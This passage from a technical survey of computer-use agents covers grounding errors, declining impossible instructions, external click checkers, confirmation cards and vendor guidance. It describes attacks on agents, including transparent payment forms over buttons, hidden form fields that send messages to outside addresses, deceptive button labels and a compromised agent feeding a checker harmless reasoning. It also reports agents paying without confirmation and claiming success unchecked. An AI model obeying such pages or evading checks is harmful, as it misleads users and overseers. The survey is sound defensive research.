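| A transparent payment form covers "Enter the blog" | No | No, because nothing looks wrong | A hit test, if the agent has specified its target |
| A decoy icon sits beside the right one | Sometimes | Yes, if it can't tell them apart | A separate check of what the icon does |
| "Place order" is gone, but "Add express delivery" remains | No | Yes | A locator that finds no match |
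| The page has two "Place order" buttons | No | Yes, by asking which one | Playwright's check for a single match |

A simple calculation shows how much missing targets can matter. Suppose the target is absent in a share *q* of steps. When it is present, the model finds it with probability *a*, and when it is absent, the model declines with probability *r*. If the model never declines by mistake, the share of steps with a wrong click is

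(1 − *q*)(1 − *a*) + *q*(1 − *r*).

If the target is missing in 2% of steps and the model never declines to click, raising its accuracy on the other steps from 95% to 99% cuts wrong clicks from 6.9% to 3.0% of all steps. Missing targets cause two-thirds of the remaining errors, and even perfect accuracy on the other steps would leave 2%. If the 99% model learned to decline in 60% of the steps where the target is missing, wrong clicks would fall to 1.8%, slightly fewer than with perfect accuracy and no declining.

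### Models that can decline

In OSWorld-G, 54 of the 564 instructions refer to something that isn't on the screen. A model that found every other target but never declined an instruction would score 90.4%. VenusBench-GD, another grounding test, also includes impossible instructions. On both tests, Zhang and colleagues separate the ability to find targets from the ability to decline impossible instructions.

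| Model | OSWorld-G: found the target | OSWorld-G: declined correctly | VenusBench-GD: found the target | VenusBench-GD: declined correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA1-32B | 72.1% | 0% | 68.9% | 0% |
| Holo1.5-72B | – | – | 73.7% | 0% |
| UI-Venus-72B | 68.8% | – | 73.5% | 51.3% |
| LookAgain-8B | 74.7% | 57.4% | 69.7% | 70.6% |
| LookAgain-32B | 78.4% | 50.0% | 71.3% | 69.6% |

Holo1.5-72B and UI-Venus-72B find targets equally well on VenusBench-GD, but one declines half of the impossible instructions and the other declines none. On OSWorld-G, the smaller LookAgain model correctly declines 31 instructions and the larger one 27, a difference too small to suggest that the larger model is worse at declining.

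Training a model to refuse can make it worse at locating targets on the screen. When Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B to answer in a single step, it scored 55.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro without refusal training and 47.6% with it, barely above the untrained model. They attribute the drop to mistaken refusals. LookAgain avoided most of this drop, apparently because it examines a specific location before deciding.

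*MEGA-GUI* (2025) presents this as a choice between catching every impossible instruction and not frustrating the user. When impossible instructions are rare, most refusals will be mistakes, even from a careful model. If 2% of instructions are impossible, and the model declines 60% of the impossible ones and 5% of the rest, about four in five refusals will be wrong. An agent could respond to a refusal by looking again or asking the user, so a mistaken refusal would usually only delay the task.

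*VenusBench-GD* (2025) suggests that models rely too heavily on the instruction and don't check it against the screen. Huang, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?*, tested this with pairs of instructions for the same phone screenshot, one possible and one impossible. Some impossible instructions contradicted themselves, such as a request to press delete to save a file. Others contradicted the screen, such as a request for the red button when every button was blue. The table covers this second kind, before and after the researchers told the model to check whether the instruction was possible.

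| Model | Possible instructions: correct | Impossible: stopped | Possible, with the added prompt: correct | Impossible, with the added prompt: stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCPM-GUI | 84.2% | 0.2% | 84.2% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 77.4% | 7.4% | 76.6% | 36.6% |
| GPT-5 | 76.2% | 1.1% | 76.2% | 48.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.7% | 11.5% | 67.2% | 42.2% |

AgentCPM-GUI was the best of the ten models at carrying out possible instructions but the worst at stopping when an instruction was impossible. The added prompt helped the general models a great deal, whereas a warning about page updates made no difference in the DynWeb tests. The results differ because here the evidence of a problem is visible on the screen, so a model can find it by checking the screenshot.

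Some models mentioned the conflict in their reasoning and clicked anyway. To address this, Huang and colleagues adjusted the models' internal activity, a technique called activation steering. They first compared this activity on possible and impossible instructions, which gave them a pattern that signals a conflict. A second pattern, *v*, separates stopping from clicking. While the model works, the software checks for the first pattern and, if the match is close enough, adds the second to the model's internal state *h*:

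*h*′ = *h* + *αv*,

where *α* sets the strength. Together with the prompt, this raised Qwen3-VL-32B's rate of correct stops from 7.4% to 71.4%, while its accuracy on possible instructions fell by only one percentage point. The method requires access to the model's internals, so a developer who uses a closed model through an online service can't apply it. The researchers also derived the patterns from the same kinds of conflict as in the test, and other kinds may be harder to detect.

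A model's uncertainty can also be estimated from repeated attempts. *SafeGround* (2026) has a model locate the same target several times and measures how widely the points scatter. If they cluster tightly, the click goes ahead; otherwise, the system can pass the decision to a stronger model. The cut-off for scatter is set using examples with known answers, so that the expected share of wrong clicks among accepted ones stays below a limit the developer chooses.

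Such a limit is reliable only if the screens in use resemble the examples. A decoy icon that attracts some of the points would increase the scatter and might be detected, but one that attracts all of them would make the model look certain. On the blog page, every point would land on "Enter the blog", and the click would go to the payment form.

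## Checking the click target outside the agent: the two-channel classifier

An agent that thinks it is clicking "Enter the blog" but makes a payment can't find the error by reviewing its reasoning, because the reasoning was correct. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Confused Deputy*, built a separate program that checks clicks before they reach the screen. They treat misreading the screen as a security flaw, because the agent approves clicking one button but its click lands on another.

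The term "confused deputy", which also fits the phone agents in the Android section, comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988). A computing company's compiler had permission to write statistics to its own folder, which also held the billing records. When a user told the compiler to save output under the billing file's name, it used its own permission to overwrite the records. Hardy's remedy is a "capability", a single reference that both identifies a file and carries the permission to write to it. A click at (960, 502) is the opposite of a capability, since it has all the agent's permissions wherever it lands.

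Liu and colleagues define the visual version as a mismatch between two elements:

*e*(actual) ≠ *e*(perceived).

The first is the element at the click point on the real screen, and the second is the one the model meant to click. Unlike Bind, from the first section, this definition also covers grounding errors. The researchers name grounding errors, altered screenshots and stale actions as causes of the mismatch. The transparent payment form on the blog page also fits the definition, though they don't list it as a cause.

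### Two comparisons before each click

The checker intercepts each click, along with the screenshot and the model's written reasoning, and works as follows:

1. Cut out a square of 100 by 100 pixels around the click point.
2. Use a small AI model to turn the picture into a list of 384 numbers, so that similar pictures get similar lists.
3. Find the most similar stored pictures of a permitted control and a restricted one.
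4. Do the same for the reasoning, using stored sentences.
5. Block the click if either the picture or the reasoning is closer to a restricted example than to a permitted one.

Similarity here is the cosine of the angle between two lists *u* and *v*,

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|),

which is 1 when they point in the same direction. If a button scores 0.8 against the closest restricted picture and 0.6 against the closest permitted one, the checker blocks the click.

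The researchers drew the stored pictures themselves. The restricted ones include red buttons labeled "Delete All", and the permitted ones include green "Save" and grey "Cancel" buttons. The stored sentences range from "disable the system firewall protection" to "save the current document to disk". The two comparisons together take about 14 milliseconds on a data-center graphics processor.

Unlike PUSV, the screenshot comparison in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, the classifier can block a click on a button that hasn't changed, because it uses stored examples.

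Liu and colleagues assume that the agent's software may be compromised, but they don't specify whether the checker takes its own screenshot. If the agent's software supplies it, an altered image would mislead the checker as well as the model. A safer checker would capture the display itself just before the click. Its screenshot would also show any pop-up that had opened since the agent took its own, but not a transparent form. The agent's software also supplies the reasoning, so a compromised agent could send the checker harmless-sounding text.

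### What the tests measured

Recall is the share of wrong or dangerous clicks that the checker blocks. Specificity is the share of acceptable clicks that it allows.

| Test | Cases | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot-Pro | 780 wrong and 260 correct clicks, on 260 screenshots | 87.4% | 88.8% |
| Neutral buttons | 10 dangerous and 10 safe scenarios | 100% | 100% |
| OS-Harm | 7 harmful and 6 safe scenarios | 100% | 67% |

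The perfect scores come from very few cases. Blocking seven out of seven harmful clicks is consistent with a true recall as low as 59%.

In the ScreenSpot-Pro test, the researchers simulated one correct click and three wrong ones on each screenshot. They don't explain how they placed the wrong clicks, but a reference to "random crops" suggests they chose random positions. A random point in a photo editor often lands on the photo or an empty panel, which looks nothing like a button. Real grounding errors often land on something near or similar to the target, such as the words "First Name" above the text box, so the checker would probably catch fewer of them.

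Accuracy also varied by program. With pictures alone, the checker judged 98% of clicks correctly in Photoshop but only 75% in Premiere, Blender and PowerPoint, where many small icons look alike. Because three-quarters of the test clicks were wrong, a checker that blocked every click would also have scored 75%.

Liu and colleagues also don't give the details of the rule behind the best result. The text comparison misjudged 24.2% of the correct clicks, or about 63. A plain "block if either" rule would have blocked all of those, but the reported specificity means the checker blocked only 29, so the best-performing rule must have relied less on the text.

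### How many blocked clicks are really wrong?

About 96% of the blocked clicks in the ScreenSpot-Pro test were wrong, mainly because most clicks in the test were wrong. Wrong clicks should be much rarer in normal use. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 clicks and 2% of them are wrong.

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong clicks | 175 | 25 | 200 |
| Correct clicks | 1,098 | 8,702 | 9,800 |

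Only 175 of the 1,273 blocked clicks, or about 14%, are wrong. In general, if a share *p* of clicks is wrong, the share of blocks that are justified is

*pr* / [*pr* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)],

where *r* is recall and *s* is specificity. For half the blocks to be justified at a 2% error rate, specificity would have to rise from 88.8% to about 98.2%.

The checker would still reduce the wrong clicks that get through from 200 to 25. But if false alarms are independent, about 91% of tasks with 20 correct clicks would have at least one false alarm. Taking another screenshot, which often resolves a false alarm from PUSV, wouldn't help here. The button would look the same, so the checker would block the click again, and someone would have to approve it.

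Liu and colleagues start from a much higher error rate, writing that 56.7% of agents' actions miss their intended target. At that rate, about 91% of blocks would be justified. They attribute the figure to Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *OSWorld-MCP*, but that study measures how many tasks agents complete, how well they choose between software tools and the screen, and how many steps they take, not how often they miss a click. The 56.7% is almost certainly the task failure rate of the best single model, Claude 4 Sonnet, which completed 43.3% of the tasks when it could use tools and take up to 50 steps.

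A task can fail even if most of its clicks are correct. Claude 4 Sonnet took about 20 steps per task. If one wrong action always ruined a task and nothing else did, an error rate of about 4% per step would make 56.7% of tasks fail. For an agent that completes 80% of 20-step tasks, which is near the lower end of the 2026 scores in the first section, the same calculation gives an error rate of about 1%. These estimates are rough, because agents can recover from wrong clicks and can fail for other reasons, but they suggest that 2% is a far more realistic assumption for the per-step error rate than 56.7%.

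### A filter for risky buttons

OS-Harm is a benchmark of harmful behavior by desktop agents. Liu and colleagues rebuilt 13 of its scenarios, and their classifier blocked all seven harmful actions. They call six of these "coincidental catches", in which the click was blocked only because the button looked dangerous. In one of those six, the harm came from attaching the wrong file to an email, which the classifier couldn't detect. Only the seventh involved a mismatch, in which the agent meant to click "Cancel" but the click went to "Install Now".

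Even that catch doesn't show that the checker detects mismatches between the picture and the reasoning, because it compares each of them only with stored examples. The picture comparison would presumably have blocked "Install Now" whatever the agent had intended.

An earlier test on a simulated security dashboard supports this. The picture comparison alone gave the right answer in all eight scenarios, without any information about the agent's intention. It blocked "Admin: Reset Credentials" both when the agent had meant to click a different button and when it had explicitly chosen that one. The two-channel classifier is therefore mainly a filter for risky controls, not a check that the click matches the intention. The table shows how such a filter and such a check should differ.

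| The agent means to click | The click reaches | Two-channel classifier | Check against the intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Place order" | "Add express delivery" | Allows it, if the button looks ordinary | Blocks it |
| "Cancel" | "Install Now" | Blocks it | Blocks it |
| "Delete All", at the user's request | "Delete All" | Blocks it | Allows it |
| "Send", to pass on stolen data | "Send" | Blocks it, if the reasoning mentions the theft | Allows it |

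The same design causes the filter's false alarms. In the OS-Harm scenarios, it blocked a legitimate email and a deletion the user had asked for, because the buttons looked the same as in the harmful cases.

The neutral-button test used grey buttons with labels such as "Send" and "Confirm". The picture comparison caught none of the ten dangerous actions, while the text comparison caught all of them. But the researchers had written reasoning that openly described the harm, such as "Sending stolen API keys to external server". An agent that clicks the wrong button by accident would give a harmless reason for the click it meant to make, and an agent tricked by a website would probably also describe its action as routine. Both comparisons would therefore probably allow a click on the wrong grey button.

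A filter can still be useful where a company knows which few buttons the agent must never press and stores pictures of them. It works less well for an agent that visits unfamiliar shops, where the "Place order" button may be green or in the shop's own colors. The text comparison also needs examples from the setting where the agent works. When Liu and colleagues took the stored sentences from a different benchmark, the comparison blocked every safe instruction.

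The checker's own software can also fail. Its image model is also used in an open-source program that routes requests to suitable AI models. vLLM's *From Text to Multimodal Routing* (2026) reports that programming errors made the deployed version choose the wrong category for 9 of 11 test images, although the same model worked correctly in the reference software. The post covers the routing program, not the tests by Liu and colleagues, but a checker with a similar fault could confidently allow the wrong clicks.

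### Do larger models still miss?

Liu and colleagues argue that larger models are only slightly better at grounding, so a separate checker will remain necessary. But their own ScreenSpot-Pro figures show that size clearly helps within one model family: Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy rises from 29.0% with 7 billion parameters to 43.6% with 72 billion. They also contrast GPT-4o, at 0.8%, with the much smaller OS-Atlas-7B, at 18.9%. This comparison shows that training on screens matters more than size, but it doesn't show that size is unimportant.

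These scores are also out of date, since the best ScreenSpot-Pro result in the previous section was 87.9%. Small models have improved as well. In *Right Click, Wrong Box*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on two working web applications. The models clicked inside the marked element 80% to 82% of the time on a code-sharing site and 90% to 91% in an online shop.

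Better grounding makes this classifier harder to justify, because a larger share of the clicks it blocks would be correct. If only 0.5% of clicks were wrong, only about 4% of the clicks it blocked would be wrong. The stronger argument for an outside check is that more accurate grounding can't fix targets that are hidden, missing or changed.

### Comparing names instead of pictures

A more direct check would have the model name its target element, then use the browser's hit test to find the element that would receive the click. If the names don't match, the software would block the click.

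On the checkout page, this check would stop a click if the model's output named "Place order" but gave the coordinates (960, 442), where the browser would find "Add express delivery". It would catch the mismatch even if the screenshot had been altered, provided the element's name came directly from the browser. Like the hit tests in earlier sections, it would also catch a click that a banner, pop-up or transparent form had redirected, but would miss a misleading label or a changed total.

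The web agent in *RunAgent SuperBrowser* (Mostafa and Saha, 2026) comes close to this. Its software compares the expected label with the text or accessibility label of the element at the click point. If another element covers the target, the software doesn't click. But if the labels differ, it searches the button's expected area and picks the candidate with the best combination of size, label and other features. Suppose the 60-pixel banner appears after the software has located "Place order". "Add express delivery" then fills that area, and the software may click it despite the poor label match. Mostafa and Saha designed the search to make clicks more reliable and didn't test it as a safety control.

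*Tactile* (2026) helps with the first half of the check on desktops. Its software identifies targets from accessibility data and on-screen text, so the agent can choose one such as the enabled "Send" button. A checker would then have a name to compare, although the agent can still use plain coordinates when neither source is reliable.

Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues (2026), in *Secure-CUA*, define the goal more strictly as "grounding integrity", which means that a command acts on the intended target whatever untrusted content is on the page. They show that a fixed plan isn't enough to ensure this. An existing agent had a secure plan to upvote a forum post, but text on the page misled the model that located the button, and in four of five runs the agent downvoted a different post.

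Their system covers untrusted content, such as reviews and advertisements, before a model chooses the action or locates the target. The software then finds the live element at the chosen coordinates and checks that the agent is allowed to use it and that it suits the action. For example, the agent can type only into an editable element. These checks don't confirm that the element is the one the model described. If the model confuses the "Title" and "Description" fields, the check passes because both are editable, and the text goes into the wrong field. The guarantee therefore depends on accurate grounding. It also requires someone to label the untrusted parts of each site, which took 18 to 123 rules per site.

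On 400 web tasks without attacks, the system succeeded in 53.55% of runs, compared with 55.12% for an ordinary agent. The system took about three times as long.

Other checkers give the screenshot to a second AI model. In *Don't Click That* (2026), this model classifies the proposed click as correct, unable to complete the task, or suspicious, and gives a confidence score. *HalluClear* (2026) comes closer to comparing the click with the agent's intention, because its judge model checks whether the elements mentioned in the agent's reasoning exist and whether the click falls inside the intended one. But the judge also receives a reference answer, which wouldn't be available during a real task.

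A name check would have its own false alarms, because different elements can do the same thing. In an online shop, for example, a product's picture and title may both open its page. Yuan and colleagues measured this by carrying out each click and comparing its effect with that of clicking the marked element. Of the clicks outside the marked element, about one in five on the code-sharing site and one in three in the shop had the intended effect. Requiring the exact element would have stopped roughly 3% to 5% of the clicks that had the intended effect.

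Comparing names would allow clicks on many of these duplicates, but it could also allow wrong clicks. For 301 of the 3,586 instructions on the code-sharing site, several elements matched the instruction but did different things. In those cases, as with the two "Place order" buttons on the checkout page, the software would also need to compare something besides the name, such as the part of the page that contains the button.

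Wang and colleagues point out that each application's developers decide what to provide through the accessibility tree. Some controls therefore have no useful name, and the checker would have to either block clicks on them or let them through unchecked.

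## Checking what a click does: confirmation cards and before-and-after comparison

Suppose a user asks an agent to submit a contact form with the user's name and message. The agent fills in both fields correctly and clicks "Submit". But the form also has a hidden field containing an outside email address, and the message goes there too. Comparing the button's name with the agent's intention wouldn't reveal this, because they match.

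*The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) uses this form to show why ordinary confirmations are weak. A typical dialog takes its text from the button's label or from the model, so the user sees only "Submit" and approves. The page supplies the label and influences what the model writes, so a dishonest page can control the description of its own action. In another example, a button labeled "Save draft" transfers 5,000 to a stranger, but the dialog asks the user to approve saving a draft.

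### How the card works

The Verifiable Action Card takes its description from the data the browser is about to send. It works with an agent that reads the DOM:

1. **Detect.** Before each action, the software checks whether it would commit the user to something. The signs are a submit button, a form that sends data with the POST method (the usual way to change something on a server), or a shortcut such as Ctrl+Enter. The label doesn't count.
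2. **Read.** The software reads the destination website, recipient, amount and any attached file from the form, including its hidden fields.
3. **Compare.** It looks for the recipient and amount in the user's original request.
4. **Assess.** The risk is "elevated" if the request doesn't mention the amount or an outside recipient, or if the user only asked for information.
5. **Show.** The card appears in the browser's own interface, where the page can't alter it. "Deny" is the default, and a low-risk action needs only one tap to approve.
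6. **Recheck.** As the browser sends the data, the software compares the recipient and amount with the approved ones and cancels the action if they differ.

On the contact form, the card shows the outside address as the recipient and warns that the user never mentioned it. The steps use fixed rules and no AI model, so almost all the added delay is the time the person takes to decide.

The last step guards against a page that shows the right recipient until the user approves, then switches to a different one. The software compares the approved values with the ones leaving the browser, so the timing of the switch doesn't matter.

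### A simulated user

Irshad and colleagues tested the card on 24 scenarios, 13 attacks and 11 ordinary tasks. A local server recorded what each form submitted, so the agents' reports of success didn't affect the scores. The fourth row in the table leaves out an extra measure that marks page text as untrusted before the model reads it.

| Condition | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed | Confirmations per ordinary task |
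|---|---|---|---|
| No confirmation | 78% | 80% | 0 |
| Ordinary confirmation | 72% | 77% | 1.00 |
| Card | 0% | 78% | 0.94 |
| Card, page text not marked | 0% | 77% | 0.95 |

The figures cover 293 trials with five models, but 248 of those trials used Gemini 2.5 Flash or gpt-oss-120b. Running every scenario three times in all four conditions would have given 288 trials for each of these two models, while the paper includes 133 and 115, respectively. The researchers excluded trials in which a model returned no action, which may explain the difference. A separate 40-trial run with GPT-4.1 had similar results.

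A short program made every decision in place of real people. With ordinary confirmations, it approved the action unless the label contained one of five words, such as "delete" or "pay", that was missing from the user's request. With the card, it denied every elevated-risk action and approved the rest. The 0% therefore means that the card's rules caught every attack the agents attempted, but it doesn't measure whether people would heed the warnings.

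The agents reached the harmful step in 76% of the attack trials with the card. If people approved one in ten of those actions, about 8% of attacks would succeed, and if they approved three in ten, about 23% would. The poor result for ordinary confirmations is more likely to apply to real people, because someone who sees only "Save draft" can't know about the transfer.

The card didn't block any ordinary task, but in those tasks either the user had supplied the recipient or amount, or the form had neither. A user who asks for "the same printer ink as last time" doesn't mention a price, so if the checkout form contains a $79 total, the rules rate the order as elevated risk and the simulated user would refuse it. A request to "email Sarah" could also trigger a warning, even if the form has her real address, because the rules catch look-alike addresses by requiring the request to include the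 full address or its domain.

### People who approve by habit

People learn to ignore warnings if they often see them for harmless actions. Irshad and colleagues cite earlier research on this effect in security dialogs and leave a study with real users for future work.

Studies of related tasks suggest that a clearer display may not be enough for people to catch an agent's errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people looked for errors in records of a computer-use agent's work. With the usual list of steps and summaries, they missed small errors that had a large effect. With a new interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve. The agent was answering questions in these tests, so the results may not carry over to a payment confirmation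 card with two or three values.

If the agent asked for confirmation less often, users would have more attention for each decision. Participants in *When Should Users Check?* (2025) wanted more than a single confirmation at the end of a task, but one said of checking every step, "I'd rather do it myself". Participants accepted fewer confirmations when the agent was accurate.

Handing the decision back to the agent doesn't solve the problem either, since phone agents also tended to approve dialogs that looked expected.

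### Effects the card can't show

The card shows what the browser sends, but what happens next depends on the server. If the shop's server also starts a monthly subscription when it receives the order, the card still shows the right shop and amount. Many shops send only a basket number and calculate the total on the server, so the card would have no amount to show. The card also has no field for the product, so it wouldn't show that the basket contains the wrong ink.

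The published rules also have gaps. If they are taken literally, no card would appear for a "Place order" control built as a link that runs a script, because it is neither a submit button nor part of a form. The rules store only one recipient, so a later address in the form overwrites an earlier one. A contact form often asks for the sender's own address, which could replace the hidden recipient address on the card.

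The card also depends on the click reaching the element the software examined, so a hit test is still necessary. On the blog page from the Operator test, the software would examine "Enter the blog" and find nothing to confirm, but the click would go to the invisible payment form.

Desktop programs are harder because many don't provide the equivalent of a web form. An accessibility tree may list a "Send" button without connecting it to a recipient. Irshad and colleagues expect the method to work for other computer-use agents if the software can determine the exact action beforehand, but they tested only a browser agent. If the software has to read the recipient from the screenshot, an altered or misleading screen could cause the same error in the software as in the agent.

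### What OpenAI, Google and Anthropic recommend

OpenAI's developer documentation sorts actions into three levels:

| Level | Examples |
|---|---|
| The user takes over | The last step of a password change, getting past a browser's security warning |
| The agent asks immediately before the action | Payments, deletions, messages, posts, software installation |
| Permission in the original request is enough | Logging in to a site the user named, uploading or renaming files |

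When Google's Gemini models propose an action, they can return a safety decision that allows the action, blocks it or requires confirmation. Seven categories of action can trigger this, including financial transactions, communication and legal agreements. Developers can turn off some of these categories, though the model may still require confirmation. Under the sample instructions, the agent fills in everything first and asks for confirmation just before the final click. Google advises against using the computer-use feature for actions "where serious errors cannot be corrected".

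An earlier version of Anthropic's *Computer use tool* recommended asking a person to confirm decisions with real-world consequences, such as making payments and accepting terms of service. The current version adds that developers should run the confirmation check before each action in a batch, because a single batch can complete a purchase or another process with several steps. OpenAI similarly tells developers to stop a batch before the first action that needs approval.

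OpenAI also tells developers to enforce these rules in their own software and not rely only on instructions to the model. Instructions alone can fail because a model can ask for confirmation only if it recognizes what an action will do. In the Operator test, the agent made the simulated payment on the blog page without asking, even though OpenAI's *Operator System Card* describes explicit confirmation for financial transactions.

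The text of the confirmation matters too. Google's sample code shows the user the explanation that came with the safety decision, but the documentation's example, "Must check check-box", doesn't say who will receive what. OpenAI asks for more detail, including what data the agent will share, with whom and why, but its sample prompts leave the model to write the text, so a dishonest page could still influence what the user reads.

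Waiting for a person also gives the page more time to change. If relevant changes happen five minutes apart on average, a user who takes a minute to answer raises the chance of a change from about 3% to about 21%. Google therefore instructs the agent to get the latest screen after the user confirms. A sample program from OpenAI checks again just before the click that the point is still inside the intended control. This detects a button that has moved, but not a pop-up on top of it or a new price.

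### Can models tell what changed?

Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes acts as if an action succeeded without checking the result. The company suggests telling the model to take a screenshot after each step and state whether the step worked. This helps only if the model can tell what changed.

In *Desktop-Delta Bench*, Pillai, Nayak and Chen (2026) tested this ability using recordings of people doing 50 kinds of office work in about 15 applications on Linux. They gave eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, two tasks.

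In the first task, the model receives one screenshot from just before an action and one from about a second later. It must identify the type of action and its details, such as the text typed or the keys pressed. There are 1,550 such pairs. The score for each type is F1, which combines precision *P* (how many of the model's "click" answers were right) with recall *R* (how many of the real clicks it found):

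F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

The table gives the best result any model achieved for each type.

| Action | Identifying the type (F1) | Exact details |
|---|---|---|
| Click | 0.96 | – |
| Text entry | 0.95 | 84.4% |
| Drag | 0.76 | – |
| Scroll | 0.72 | 90.9% |
| Key command | 0.66 | 46.4% |

The click score is less impressive than it looks, because 71% of the actions are clicks and a model that always answered "click" would score 0.83 for clicks and 0 for everything else. Positions were scored separately, because a click or drag can be slightly off target and still be right.

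The second task tests whether a model can follow a longer process. The model receives three shuffled screenshots, often taken minutes apart, and must put them in order. In 105 of the 463 sets, one screenshot comes from a different recording, much as an old window or the wrong file might appear in an agent's history. The model isn't told which sets are mixed. The best model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, got 65.1% of the ordinary sets and 65.7% of the mixed sets completely right, compared with 8.3% for random guessing. These figures don't measure whether a model can tell if a particular click worked.

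The errors differed between models:

- **Copying the given order.** GLM-4.6V and MiniMax M3 simply repeated the order in which they received the screenshots in 38% to 46% of their wrong answers.
- **Finding the odd one out but not the sequence.** Claude Opus 4.8 identified the unrelated screenshot in up to 97.1% of the mixed sets. It then put the other two in the right order only about 53% of the time, which is hardly better than a coin toss.
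- **Losing track after new instructions.** The models did worst on recordings in which the task changed partway through, such as a late cancellation. The best average there was under 48%.

Telling the models the task made them better at finding unrelated screenshots, by 6.9 percentage points on average, but slightly worse at ordering the ordinary sets.

A real agent already knows which action it took, which makes its job easier than the benchmark task. But it also has to handle unclear cases that the benchmark leaves out. Human reviewers removed 43% of the original before-and-after pairs, including those where the screenshots didn't clearly show the action's effect or where several actions could explain the change. The remaining pairs show actions that had a visible effect, so the benchmark doesn't measure how well a model notices that nothing happened. All eight models predate GPT-6 Astra,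 and newer models may do better.

Some effects hardly appear on the screen. Pillai and colleagues point out that a saved file and an unsaved one may differ by a single character in the title bar. Reopening the file is a better test than comparing screenshots. OpenAI's sample programs also check the result directly. One has the agent create a visitor badge for Mira, then uses ordinary code to confirm that the page contains "Badge ready: Mira" before reporting success. As with the repaired Firefox test, the developer has to know the right result in advance.

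### Matching the check to the action

Checking afterwards is enough when a mistake is easy to correct. If a menu doesn't open, the agent can see this in the next screenshot and click again. After a payment or a message, the check comes too late to prevent the mistake, although the user may still be able to cancel an order.

| Action | Can the agent undo it? | Before the click | After the click |
|---|---|---|---|
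| Opening a menu | Yes | Hit test | New screenshot |
| Moving a file to the trash | Usually | Check the file's name | Look in the trash |
| Placing an order | Sometimes, if the shop allows it | Hit test, total and recipient, user's approval | Look at recent orders before any retry |
| Sending a message | Rarely | Hit test, recipient and text, user's approval | Look in the sent folder before any retry |
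| Deleting permanently | No | Check exactly what will go, user's approval | Confirm that nothing else is missing |

A rough calculation shows why the user's approval belongs only in the lower rows. Suppose 1% of the agent's clicks are wrong, and answering a confirmation takes 10 seconds. A wrong menu also takes about 10 seconds to correct, so corrections average 0.1 seconds per menu click, and asking first would take a hundred times as long as it could save. For $79 orders that the user can't return, mistakes cost an average of $0.79 per order, while 10 seconds of the user's time is worth about $0.06 at $20 an hour. Asking is worthwhile there even if the user notices only one in ten of the wrong orders.

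The software should run its automatic checks before it asks the user to approve an order or a message, so that the user doesn't spend time reviewing a click that would miss its target. It has to repeat the checks after the approval, because the page may have changed while the user was deciding.

The agent may also need to ask for confirmation earlier than the final click. OpenAI counts typing sensitive data into a form as sending it, since a page can read a field as soon as the agent fills it in. The agent therefore has to ask before it types a password or a medical detail, rather than waiting until it reaches "Submit".
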